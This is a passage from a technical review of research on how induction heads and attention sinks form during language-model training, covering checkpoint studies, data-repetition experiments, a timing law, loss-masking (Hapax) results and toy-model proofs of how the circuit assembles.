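Xu then screened every head at every checkpoint, including those that later dropped out, and found that the early and final sets were quite different. Their Jaccard overlap, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. In Pythia, two of the five early heads stayed, three dropped out and one joined later, so two of the six heads were in both sets.

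Overlap can be low because heads were replaced or because new ones were added. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the overlap is low because the circuit grew from one head to three. Only Pythia and OLMoE show heads being replaced. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads went from attending to the correct token at 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times by the end.

To find out whether the former induction heads still mattered, Xu switched them off and measured how often the model completed a repeated pair correctly. The answer depended on what each head had become:

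| Heads switched off at the end of training | Final role | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three former induction heads | Attend to the first token | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, one former induction head (layer 10) | Attends to the first token | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, one former induction head (layer 6) | Attends to the earlier copy of the current token | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, one head that never did induction (layer 3) | Attends to the earlier copy of the current token | −3.2 |
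| Pythia, the final induction heads | Induction | −3.8 |

The heads in Pythia that ended up attending to the first token were important earlier in training. Switching them off soon after they formed lowered performance by 10.2 points, but by the end of training they contributed nothing measurable.

Duplicate-token heads, which find the earlier copy of the current token, still contributed. Xu describes finding the copy as a step in induction. It is the first step in pointer arithmetic, but it isn't a separate step in the standard circuit, where the induction head does the matching itself. OLMoE may therefore rely partly on something like pointer arithmetic. Xu didn't test this, and no other model in the study had a head that changed in this way.

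At the end of training the models completed only about 4% to 5% of the test pairs correctly, so a loss of 3 points is most of their accuracy. Xu calls the induction capability stable throughout training, yet accuracy soon after formation must have been above 10% for an ablation to lower it by 10 points. Either the capability weakened or the test, which plants one repeated pair in random tokens, became a poorer measure of it. Xu also had only one training run of each model, and the heads that drop out probably vary between runs.

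Other researchers have seen heads change function during training. Yin and Steinhardt report that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost their induction scores as they took on the new function. They never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. Tigges and colleagues also saw heads change function in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on a task where the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One head began copying the correct name after 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task by the same general method.

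*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that induction heads can also persist in models with 3 billion parameters that gain layers during training. Most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training came from copies of early ones. One early head kept a high score but was no longer in the top 2% of heads by the end, although three of its copies were.

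During training, a head that performs induction well can stop doing so, and another head can take it up hundreds of billions of tokens later. This turnover is evidence against the idea that random starting weights happen to create the circuit and training only preserves it. Something in training keeps favouring induction, whichever heads perform it.

### First-token heads and the word "architectural"

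Many heads in trained models give most of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink and often regard it as a way for a head to do nothing, since softmax forces it to attend to something. By the end of training, between 58% and 81% of the heads in Xu's three models behaved this way. Once a head started doing this, it never stopped, though some heads did stop being induction heads.

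None of them were in layers 0 and 1, the two lowest layers, at any checkpoint of any model. Xu concludes that this is "an architectural property, not a learned outcome". If constancy throughout training were enough to show that something comes from the architecture, the method would be very useful for induction heads too. But it isn't enough, as the counts of first-token heads by layer show:

| Layer | Pythia 1B, step 1 | Pythia 1B, end | OLMo 1B, first checkpoint | OLMo 1B, end |
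|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

At step 1, no layer of Pythia had any first-token heads, including the layers that later had many, so their absence at that stage shows only that the network is untrained. Layers 2 and 3 of Pythia never developed any, but in OLMo almost all the heads in those layers became first-token heads, so a layer that has none throughout training does not necessarily lack them because of the architecture. Layer 2 of OLMoE had none until about halfway through training, after 2.5 trillion tokens, and anyone who had stopped checking earlier could have concluded that it would never have any.

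The evidence from the start of training is also more limited than it seems, because only Pythia has a checkpoint near initialisation. OLMo's earliest public checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens, and OLMoE's after 20 billion.

Strictly, the claim that a first layer cannot contain a first-token head is false, because there is a counterexample. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a model with one layer and one head, trained on a task where it must respond only to a trigger token. At every other position, the head gave nearly all its attention to position 1.

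That model's texts began with a special marker, which makes the first position easy to recognise. Without one, recognising it may be difficult in layer 0. If the text opens with an ordinary token and the model uses rotary encoding, nothing in a first-layer key identifies its token as the first. This is less of a problem in layer 1, because only the first position is limited to attending to itself, and layer 0 could encode that in its output for layer 1 to use.

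More likely, the lower layers are empty because first-token heads, like induction heads, depend on output that an earlier layer learns to produce. In Meta's LLaMA3 8B, the first layer's MLP makes the vector at the first token extremely large. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing this contribution eliminated attention sinks at every depth. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in the older Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token jumps around layer 2, where that token's vector also suddenly grows.

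GPT-2 forms attention sinks differently from some other models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces its sinks to three learned components, each of which is missing from at least one other model that also has sinks. Training determines which layer writes the signal that produces the sinks, although the architecture prevents any layer from reading what a later layer writes.

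The architecture does affect first-token heads in the third sense of "built in", as an inductive bias. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that these heads appear only after enough effective training on enough data. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, they did not appear when the experimenters replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights needn't sum to 1. Xu's explanation, that a first-token head would not be useful so low in the network, also fits this sense better than the strict one.

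The number of induction heads in one-layer models also stays at zero throughout training, but the argument about keys rules them out for every possible setting of the weights. No comparable argument rules out first-token heads in layers 0 and 1.

### What checkpoints cannot explain

Checkpoints show the order of events but not why gradient descent moved the weights toward induction. All the language models in these studies were Transformers trained on text or code, so it remains unclear how much of the tendency to learn induction came from the architecture and how much from the data. Wang and colleagues found that four seeds of their small model used different heads for induction but developed a very similar overall organisation. They attribute this similarity to the architecture and the data together, but their runs could not separate the two effects because neither the architecture nor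 the data varied.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) offers a law for when the heads appear. This doesn't settle the matter either, because several explanations of why they appear are compatible with accurate predictions of the timing.

Ablation doesn't fill the gap either. Barez and colleagues point out that removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Ablating Pythia's former induction heads at the final checkpoint would wrongly suggest that they had never mattered.

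## Experiments that change the training data and settings

A Transformer with the right architecture can finish training without developing an induction head. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider showed this in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* by training the same small network many times under different conditions. The network had two layers of eight heads each, so in every run it had the connections that an induction circuit needs.

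The researchers began with a billion tokens of English web text, cut into chunks as long as the model's context, the stretch of text it can read at once. With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no induction heads formed. Raw prefix-matching scores are misleading for contexts this short, because a head with only four tokens to choose from often attends to the right one by luck. They simulated random attention and found that a head had to score above 0.72 with a 4-token context, or above 0.16 with a 16-token one, to be clearly better than chance.

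More than 95% of these short chunks contained no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would have had almost nothing to predict. Tom Lieberum's models learned induction from synthetic data with a context of four tokens, so the short length itself is probably not the obstacle. To test repetition directly, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the share of chunks that contained a repeated pair. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. Above that, a higher share made the scores rise faster and end higher, but had no clear effect on when they started rising.

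At a given context size, the runs that formed induction heads used the same code as the runs that didn't, so the architecture doesn't guarantee induction heads even after a billion tokens of training. Testing an untrained network could not show this.

### Burstiness

The idea that repetition matters comes from earlier experiments with images. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) showed a Transformer eight handwritten characters with their labels, then a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either memorise the labels or look them up in the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight. Training on more of these sequences made the model look labels up more and memorise less, and so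 did a larger number of rare characters. Natural language has both properties. A rare surname, for example, tends to occur several times in any text that mentions it.

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, reproduced these effects in a network with two attention layers of one head each, and traced the sudden improvement in label lookup to the formation of an induction head. The network always ended up memorising labels unless every sequence was bursty. This makes sense for that task, because memorised labels work on every sequence, while lookup fails when the sequence doesn't contain the answer. Memorisation has less of an advantage on ordinary text, since no model can memorise which surname will follow "Mrs" in a novel it has never seen.

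### Frequency and reliability

A bursty text differs from other text in two ways that matter to an induction head. The head gets more chances to make a prediction, and more of its predictions are right. Aoyama and colleagues measure these separately:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens in a text that have already occurred in it.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens after which the same token comes as before.

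In the text "A B C D E F A B E F", the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the text's frequency is 0.4. The second A and the second E have the same next tokens as the first, B and F. But the second B comes before E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four repeats therefore have the same next token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

The researchers generated artificial text from the pair statistics of web text and imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. No model formed induction heads when the reliability was 0.1, at any frequency tested. At a frequency of 0.1, every model trained on text with a reliability of 0.3 or more formed them.

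The total number of repeated pairs therefore can't determine whether induction heads form. A frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9, because the product is 0.09 in both cases, but only the text with rare but reliable repetition produced induction heads. In the other text, a head that copied what came last time would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

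To summarise the grid, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the best prefix-matching score in each model:

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln f + 1.251 ln r + 2.322)),

where f is frequency, r is reliability, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The larger coefficient on ln r means that the score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. The score is 0.5 when the expression in the outer brackets is zero, and solving for r gives the boundary

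reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

The curve marks a score of 0.5, so weaker heads can form just below the curve, as they did at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3.

The boundary doesn't carry over to natural text. In the web text the researchers used, 64-token stretches had an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. The formula requires a reliability of 0.30 at that frequency, yet models with a 64-token context formed induction heads on this text. In 1,024-token stretches, the average reliability was 0.14, still below the required 0.21.

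I suspect the averages obscure the repetition that matters. The artificial text applied the same rates to every token, but in real text a name may be followed by the same token every time, while "the" hardly ever is. Reliability also varied widely between passages, with a standard deviation at 64 tokens of 0.09, which is larger than the average. The trade-off between frequency and reliability is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

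The amount of repetition also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and those pieces recur together. In the same web text, again at 64 tokens, reliability was 0.06 with LLaMA-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 0.09 with T5's vocabulary of about 32,000. The text mattered more. With GPT-2's tokenizer, reliability was 0.07 in the web text but 0.35 in the Pile, the mixed collection used to train Pythia. Designers can therefore make induction more useful by changing the tokenizer or the training text, without changing the network.

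### Languages in which repetition is not enough

Aoyama and colleagues also invented nine languages to test whether anything besides repetition matters. In six of them, each token influenced which token came next, while in the other three, the underlying rules made each token independent of its neighbour. The languages also differed in whether tokens fell into categories with similar behaviour and in how often each token appeared. Some were Zipfian, like natural languages, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones.

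When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, all six languages with dependence between neighbours produced induction heads, and the three without it did not. When both were 0.1, none of the languages produced them. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary, only the Zipfian language with both categories and dependence between neighbours produced them. This language is also the one most like natural language.

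Whether the three cases under heavy repetition count as failures depends on how one measures an induction head. Prefix-matching scores were low, but some heads still raised the logit of the correct token, and some models predicted it. These models seem to have learned to continue patterns by other means. Pointer arithmetic wouldn't explain this, because it would also score well on prefix matching. Aoyama and colleagues don't know what the mechanism is. They also point out that imposing repetition makes later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the text wasn't free of dependence. The experiment shows that the standard attention pattern failed to form, but not that the models failed to learn induction.

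The measures agreed much better on the 60-model grid. Even there, training on the most repetitive text produced heads that attended almost perfectly but had only a moderate effect on the output.

### When position gives the answer away

Even perfectly reliable repetition may not produce an induction head if the model has an easier way to find the answer. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which each sequence contained a trigger token, then an answer, and later the same trigger again, after which the model had to repeat the answer. The number of unrelated tokens before the first trigger always equalled the number between the answer and the second trigger. If that number is 3, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger is at position 9. A model can then learn to attend from position 9 to position 5 without matching any tokens.

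A model trained only on sequences with a gap of 3 relied mainly on this shortcut. When the gap varied from 3 to 8, token matching became dominant. Each gap trains a different link between positions, such as 9 to 5 or 11 to 6, so varying the gap divides the training signal among these links. Token matching looks for the position marked as preceded by the trigger, which works for every gap, so every sequence helps train it.

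To measure how concentrated the gaps are, Kawata and colleagues use the ratio

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of all values of q/ℓ),

where q is the share of sequences with gap ℓ. With a single gap, R is 1. With gaps from 3 to 8 in equal shares, it is about 0.27. They prove that token matching wins when R is low enough, and that the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the number of possible triggers. More triggers make induction harder to learn because each one's match gets less of the training signal.

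The proof covers a one-layer model trained in two large steps. The model's input already includes the identity of the previous token, so the proof applies only to the matching half of the circuit. But a three-layer Transformer that had to learn everything by ordinary training showed the same trend, with a more gradual transition. The architecture allowed both solutions, and the variety of the data determined which one the model learned.

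### Which training examples promote induction heads

In natural text, the training examples that most help induction heads form are often ones that a person would discard. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, by Chen, Luo and Pan, traced the induction heads of small Pythia models back to individual training examples. It used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how giving an example slightly more weight would change the trained model. Researchers usually apply influence functions to the model's loss, but this study applied them to the behaviour of a single head.

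The highest-ranked examples were extremely repetitive. They included LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), XML, program code, database rows, and junk such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence.

An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues retrained four models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, through the period when induction heads normally form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Adding copies of those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect. Examples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the others, so they seem to promote induction heads in general.

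The researchers then had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential examples and write programs to generate more such examples. Adding this artificial data raised prefix-matching scores by 10% to 16% in the four models. The 160-million-parameter model improved more with patterns found using the 14-million-parameter model than with patterns found using the larger model itself.

Runs with and without the repetitive examples eventually reached similar scores, so the examples mainly affected how fast the induction heads formed, and the rest of the text was enough to produce the heads.

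Influential examples are spread evenly through training, which suggested that induction heads can form suddenly without special data at that moment. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from as early as step 1,000 or as late as step 2,000. The substitutes still promoted induction heads better than random examples did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training signal accumulates steadily until the mechanism emerges. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that K-composition grew slowly long before scores jumped.

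### A law for the timing

If the signal accumulates steadily, it should be possible to predict how much training induction heads need. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a law to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

N is the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form, B is the number of sequences in each batch, and C is the context size in tokens. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000.

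For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the two powers are about 5.7 and 13.9, and their product is about 80. Multiplying by 574,000 gives a prediction of about 46 million tokens. In three runs with these settings and different seeds, the heads began to form after about 53 million tokens on average. For Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the powers are about 79 and 18, and the law gives about 0.8 billion tokens.

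With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after more tokens but fewer weight updates. Dividing the token count by B × C, the number of tokens in each batch, gives about 2,800 updates in the first case and 390 in the second. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. A larger batch gives a better estimate of which way to move the weights, but doubling the batch size doesn't make the estimate twice as good.

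The law doesn't depend on model size. When the researchers included model size, its coefficient was −0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A model with a hundred times as many parameters doesn't begin to form induction heads any sooner if it trains with the same batch and context sizes.

The law helps explain why published onset figures differ so much, including the roughly hundredfold gap between the models of Fittschen and colleagues and those of Olsson and colleagues. Fittschen and colleagues used the same batch size as the 46-million-token example. Training settings alone make an 18-fold difference between the two worked examples, so they can account for a large part of a gap this large.

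Part of the remaining difference comes from how onset is defined. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight lines to each curve of prefix-matching scores and count the first bend as the onset. This dates the beginning of the rise, whereas others often report when the scores are already high. That may be why the law gives 0.8 billion tokens for Pythia, while Tigges and colleagues report that its induction heads emerge at around 2 billion.

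The correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts exaggerates how well the law works, because both counts include B × C and would rise together even if the law predicted the number of updates badly. A better test fits the law to 80% of the models and predicts the number of updates for the rest. Across five such tests, the law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

The law may also fail for very long contexts. In one set of runs, induction heads seemed to form later again at the largest context sizes, possibly because the model had to find the right token among more distractors. Aoyama and colleagues don't know whether this reversal is systematic.

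### Training without a reward for copying

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested what happens when a model is trained on ordinary, repetitive text but gets no credit for predicting the repetitions. They used the 3-million-parameter architecture that Wang and colleagues had followed through training. They measured how strongly each training token engaged the induction circuit of a finished model. Then they trained 16 new models, four for each of four ways of weighting those tokens in the loss.

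When these tokens had a weight of zero, how well the model predicted them did not affect training, and almost no induction heads formed. Doubling or quadrupling the normal weight made the heads form earlier and score higher. Models trained with the normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with four times that weight often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, so in this small model the earlier half of the circuit also depended on repetition.

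Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment on a 1-billion-parameter model. Their method, Hapax, removes a token from the loss whenever it completes a pair that has already occurred in the context. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, although the model still read them. After 5,000 steps, a normally trained model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. A control model with the same number of tokens removed from the loss at random scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens in the loss doesn't explain the difference.

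In normal training, 12 of the model's 128 heads suddenly reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. In the Hapax model, only one head ever passed 0.8, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

Hapax also penalises copying, as well as removing the reward for it, because an induction head that copies the earlier continuation is wrong wherever the model's predictions count towards the loss. Suppose "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text. If "Dursley" follows "Mrs" again, the prediction doesn't count. If "Potter" follows instead, the prediction does count, and a head that promoted "Dursley" has made the loss worse.

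Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six made the token they attended to less likely, compared with two of ten in the normal model. This is probably because finding the earlier continuation is still useful under Hapax for ruling it out. The experiment therefore shows that training can prevent most induction heads from forming, but it doesn't show whether they would form if training neither encouraged nor discouraged them.

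The Hapax model still learned new tasks from examples in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that require a model to produce its own answer, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 19.5% for the Hapax model and 20.6% for the normal one. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one may appear among the examples, where a model can copy it. When the researchers excluded these cases, the Hapax model scored higher than the normal one, 22.1% to 15.1%. It also acquired this ability at about the same time as the normal model.

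This weakens the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but some copying survived in the Hapax model and might have contributed. A stricter version of Hapax also excluded pairs that closely resembled earlier ones, which removed 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. When answers were excluded from the examples, this model and the normal one differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter model still did better on 16 of them.

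The experiment also shows that most of the sudden improvement Olsson and colleagues measured came from better copying. Şahin and colleagues found that the loss gap between the 50th and 500th tokens rose suddenly in normal training but not under Hapax. When they calculated the gap using only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the normal model showed no sudden rise either.

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues changed the training data and found that induction heads and a loss gap used to measure in-context learning grew or shrank together. They took this as causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning. The evidence is good for copying but much weaker for tasks like naming capitals, which the loss gap hardly reflects.

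Şahin and colleagues suggest that some prefix matching survived Hapax because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word, and later heads can match the information they leave about the previous token. To test this, they took the output of an early layer, which contained this information, from a model trained for 5,000 steps and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest were also among the five strongest at the end of normal training.

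A score of 0.122 is well below that of a working induction head, but the overlap suggests that random starting weights can give particular heads an advantage. Fittschen and colleagues found no such advantage when they reused starting weights, but they changed the token embeddings, which Şahin and colleagues did not change.

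## How gradient descent assembles the circuit

A working induction circuit lowers the loss on repeated text in the training data, but half a circuit barely lowers it. A previous-token head's output doesn't help with induction until a later head matches against it, and finding the right token doesn't help until the later head's output raises that token's logit. Gradient descent responds only to immediate improvements in the loss, so early in training every part of the circuit gets a very weak gradient.

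Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model that learns three vectors whose product must match a target. The effect is easier to see with three single numbers, a, b and c, and the loss

½ (1 − abc)².

Gradient descent raises a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.01, that rate is about 0.0001, because b and c are both tiny. If b and c were already 1, it would be 0.99, nearly ten thousand times higher. As the numbers grow, each one speeds up the other two. They take about 90 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 0.1, about 8 more to reach 0.5, and less than 1.5 more to reach 0.9. After the first 90 units, the loss has fallen by only 0.2%.

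Setting some of the numbers to 1 in advance removes most of the wait:

| Numbers still to learn | Time to grow from 0.01 to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Three | 99.5 |
| Two | 5.3 |
| One | 2.3 |

With one number left to learn, there is no plateau at all, and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

From the first step of training a small Transformer, Singh and colleagues replaced some of its internal values with the ones a finished circuit would produce, and let the rest of the network learn. They call this method clamping and borrowed the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons.

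The network had two attention layers and no MLPs. It was given two handwritten characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. Every sequence paired characters and labels at random, so memorising the pairs didn't help. The network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then suddenly rose to 99.99%.

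For the clamping experiments, they kept only one head in the second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching, and copying the label to the output | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
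| Copying the label to the output | The previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token head and matching | Copying the label to the output | Smooth decline |
| The previous-token head and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

In the toy model, the loss drops suddenly when several parts have to develop together, but not when the model has only matching or only copying left to learn. The researchers intervened during training, so this evidence is causal, unlike observations of saved checkpoints.

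Earlier work underestimated the importance of copying. Most accounts of induction heads focus on how the head finds the right token and assume that it can then output it. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of labels, copying took much longer to learn, but matching did not. Increasing the number of characters slowed matching instead. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

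The full network had eight heads in its second layer. At the end of training, the strongest head alone gave 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Any single head could also learn the task with the others switched off throughout training, but it learned more slowly than the full network. The extra heads therefore seem to help the circuit form, even though the trained network doesn't need them all.

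### Nineteen dimensions, of which three matter

Clamping shows that the parts of the circuit depend on each other, but not how they start to form when none of them is supplied. Muşat and colleagues worked that out mathematically for a simplified network.

The network's input is a list of N pairs, each consisting of an item and its label, followed by one of the items again. The network must output that item's label. For "A 3 B 7 C 5 B", the answer is 7. The items and labels are random vectors, new in every list, so the network can't memorise them. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The network can use these position vectors to get from a label back to its item, but it has to learn how.

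The network has two attention layers with one head each, then a linear output layer. A single matrix in each head replaces both W_Q and W_K, and the network has no value matrices or MLPs. Each layer concatenates its output with the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap. If each vector has D numbers, the network has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 for D = 64.

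Muşat and colleagues proved that if all these weights start at zero, they stay within a 19-dimensional subspace throughout training. Nineteen numbers are therefore enough to describe the whole network at every step, whatever the size of D or the length of the list.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose we apply the same rotation F to every item and label. The data contain no preferred direction, so the rotated data have the same distribution as before, and the average gradient must be the same too. But rotating the inputs also turns a block G of the gradient into F G Fᵀ. Therefore

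G = F G Fᵀ

for every rotation F, and only multiples of the identity matrix have this property. Blocks that compare positions can also contain a multiple of the swap that links a label to its item. Every block of the gradient therefore has at most two free numbers, and many have none. Weights of zero fit this form and every update preserves it, so training never leaves it. In total, this allows three free numbers in the first attention layer, twelve in the second and four in the output layer.

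In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction circuit:

| Number | Part of the circuit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| α | Previous-token head | Each label attends to the item before it |
| β | Matching | The final item attends to the label marked with the same item |
| γ | Copying | The network outputs the label it attended to |

When Muşat and colleagues held the other 16 dimensions at zero and trained only these three, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. The proof covers the 19 dimensions, but the claim that three of them are enough is based on these experiments.

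### Which part comes first

In the toy model, three numbers that started at exactly zero would never change. The attention network can start from zero because a head with zero weights still attends evenly to all the tokens up to that point and returns their average.

This average gets copying started. It includes the correct label as one of 2N + 1 tokens, so outputting the average is slightly better than outputting nothing. The gradient for γ is proportional to 1/N.

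Matching has a weaker signal. The untrained first layer gives each position the average of all tokens so far. Suppose the item at the end of the list is the one from the last pair. Its label is the only label whose average contains that item, because no position can attend to a later one. The item makes up 1/(2N) of that average, and the second layer gives the label only about 1/(2N) of its attention. The gradient for β contains both factors, so it is proportional to 1/N². With ten pairs, their product is about 1/400.

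Once copying and matching work, a clearer mark on each label directly improves predictions. The gradient for α is then strong, so the previous-token head forms quickly.

Muşat and colleagues proved that, of the three numbers, copying passes ½ first, followed by matching and then previous-token attention. For long lists, copying takes time proportional to the number of pairs, N, while the complete circuit takes time proportional to N². Most of the wait for the complete circuit is spent waiting for matching.

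These results need several assumptions, and each has a cost:

| Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|
| All weights start at zero | Real networks start from random weights. Zero weights would also keep several heads in one layer identical, so the proof needs one head per layer. |
| One matrix replaces W_Q and W_K | Standard heads have two. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because each one's gradient contains the other as a factor. |
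| The data are isotropic, meaning that they favour no direction | No item can be more common than another or resemble another, as words do. |
| There are no MLPs | The proof leaves out layers that learn other things, such as common word pairs, at the same time. |
| Each update uses the average over all possible data | Real training uses small batches, which add noise. |
| For the timing, only α, β and γ can change, the input vectors are perpendicular, and the final item always comes from the last pair | If the item came from an earlier pair, the averages at later labels would contain it too, and the correct label would stand out less. |

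Small random weights probably behave much like zero weights in a network this simple, and the weights did have the predicted form after training with ordinary small batches. The symmetry assumption is harder to relax for language, because swapping "the" and "Dursley" throughout English text would greatly change its statistics.

### A detour through single-token counts

A network can learn a simpler way to use its context before it learns induction. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences from Markov chains with two or three symbols. Each sequence came from a new random chain, so the network had to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence itself.

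The best method is again to count what followed the current symbol earlier. With two symbols, the estimated probability that a given symbol comes next is

(c + 1) / (n + 2),

where n is the number of times the current symbol has already had a successor, and c is the number of times that successor was the symbol in question. In "A B A B A B A", the first three A's were all followed by B, so the estimate for B is 4/5. A network that only counted single symbols would favour A, which makes up four of the seven.

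The two-layer networks began by giving every symbol the same probability. They soon learned to predict from single-symbol counts. Their loss then barely improved for a long time before dropping suddenly as the previous-token head and the induction head formed. The loss of a one-layer network never made this last drop.

Relying on single-symbol counts first seems to slow learning of the full solution. When Edelman and colleagues trained networks on chains in which these counts carried no information, the networks learned the full solution much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. Changing the chains also changes other statistics, so this result is good evidence for a delay but doesn't isolate its cause.

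To explain the detour, they analysed a smaller model with only two sets of weights. One set determines how far back the first layer looks, and the other determines which symbols the second layer treats as matching. After one gradient step, the matching weights begin to favour identical symbols, but the look-back weights mostly favour the current position, which is no use for induction. While the matching weights have hardly changed, a first layer that looks at the current position produces exactly the single-symbol solution. The look-back weights favour the previous position most only at the second step, once the matching weights provide a signal.

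The first layer also starts attending three or five positions back, although only attending one position back is useful in the end. Edelman and colleagues predicted this pattern from the small model and then found it in real Transformers, where it appeared shortly before the induction head formed. With two symbols, this happens because the symbol right after an A and the symbol three places after it are both usually B if the symbols tend to alternate, and both usually A if they tend to repeat. Attending three positions back therefore gives a weaker version of the right information. Attending two back doesn't, because the symbol two places after an A is usually another A in either case.

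They also proved that two gradient steps can take the small model to the full solution. For the second step, they replaced the random chains with especially informative ones, so the proof doesn't cover training on the same data throughout.

### Two weak biases

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy explain why training leaves this plateau in the right direction. They used ten-symbol Markov chains and reduced the network until two numbers accounted for nearly all the change: δ, the strength of attention to the previous token, and β, the strength of matching.

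A rough calculation suggests that near the plateau, the loss depends only on the product of β and δ. If so, making both negative would lower the loss as much as making both positive. But with negative values, the first layer avoids the previous token and the second layer avoids matches, so they don't form an induction head. A more careful calculation shows two small effects that push both β and δ upward.

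Gradient descent pushes δ because random chains have a slight tendency to return to the symbol they were at two steps earlier. Averaged over the ten symbols, the chance of this is about 10.8%, compared with the 10% we might expect. The extra 0.8 points come from symbols that happen to follow themselves. This makes the previous token a slightly better guess for the next token than a random one, so it is worth a little more attention.

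The push on β works much like the start of matching in the item-label network. If B often follows A, then A often occurs just before B and is slightly over-represented in the first layer's average at B. At position i, the average covers i tokens, so the excess is proportional to 1/i. Adding this up over a sequence of length N gives

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

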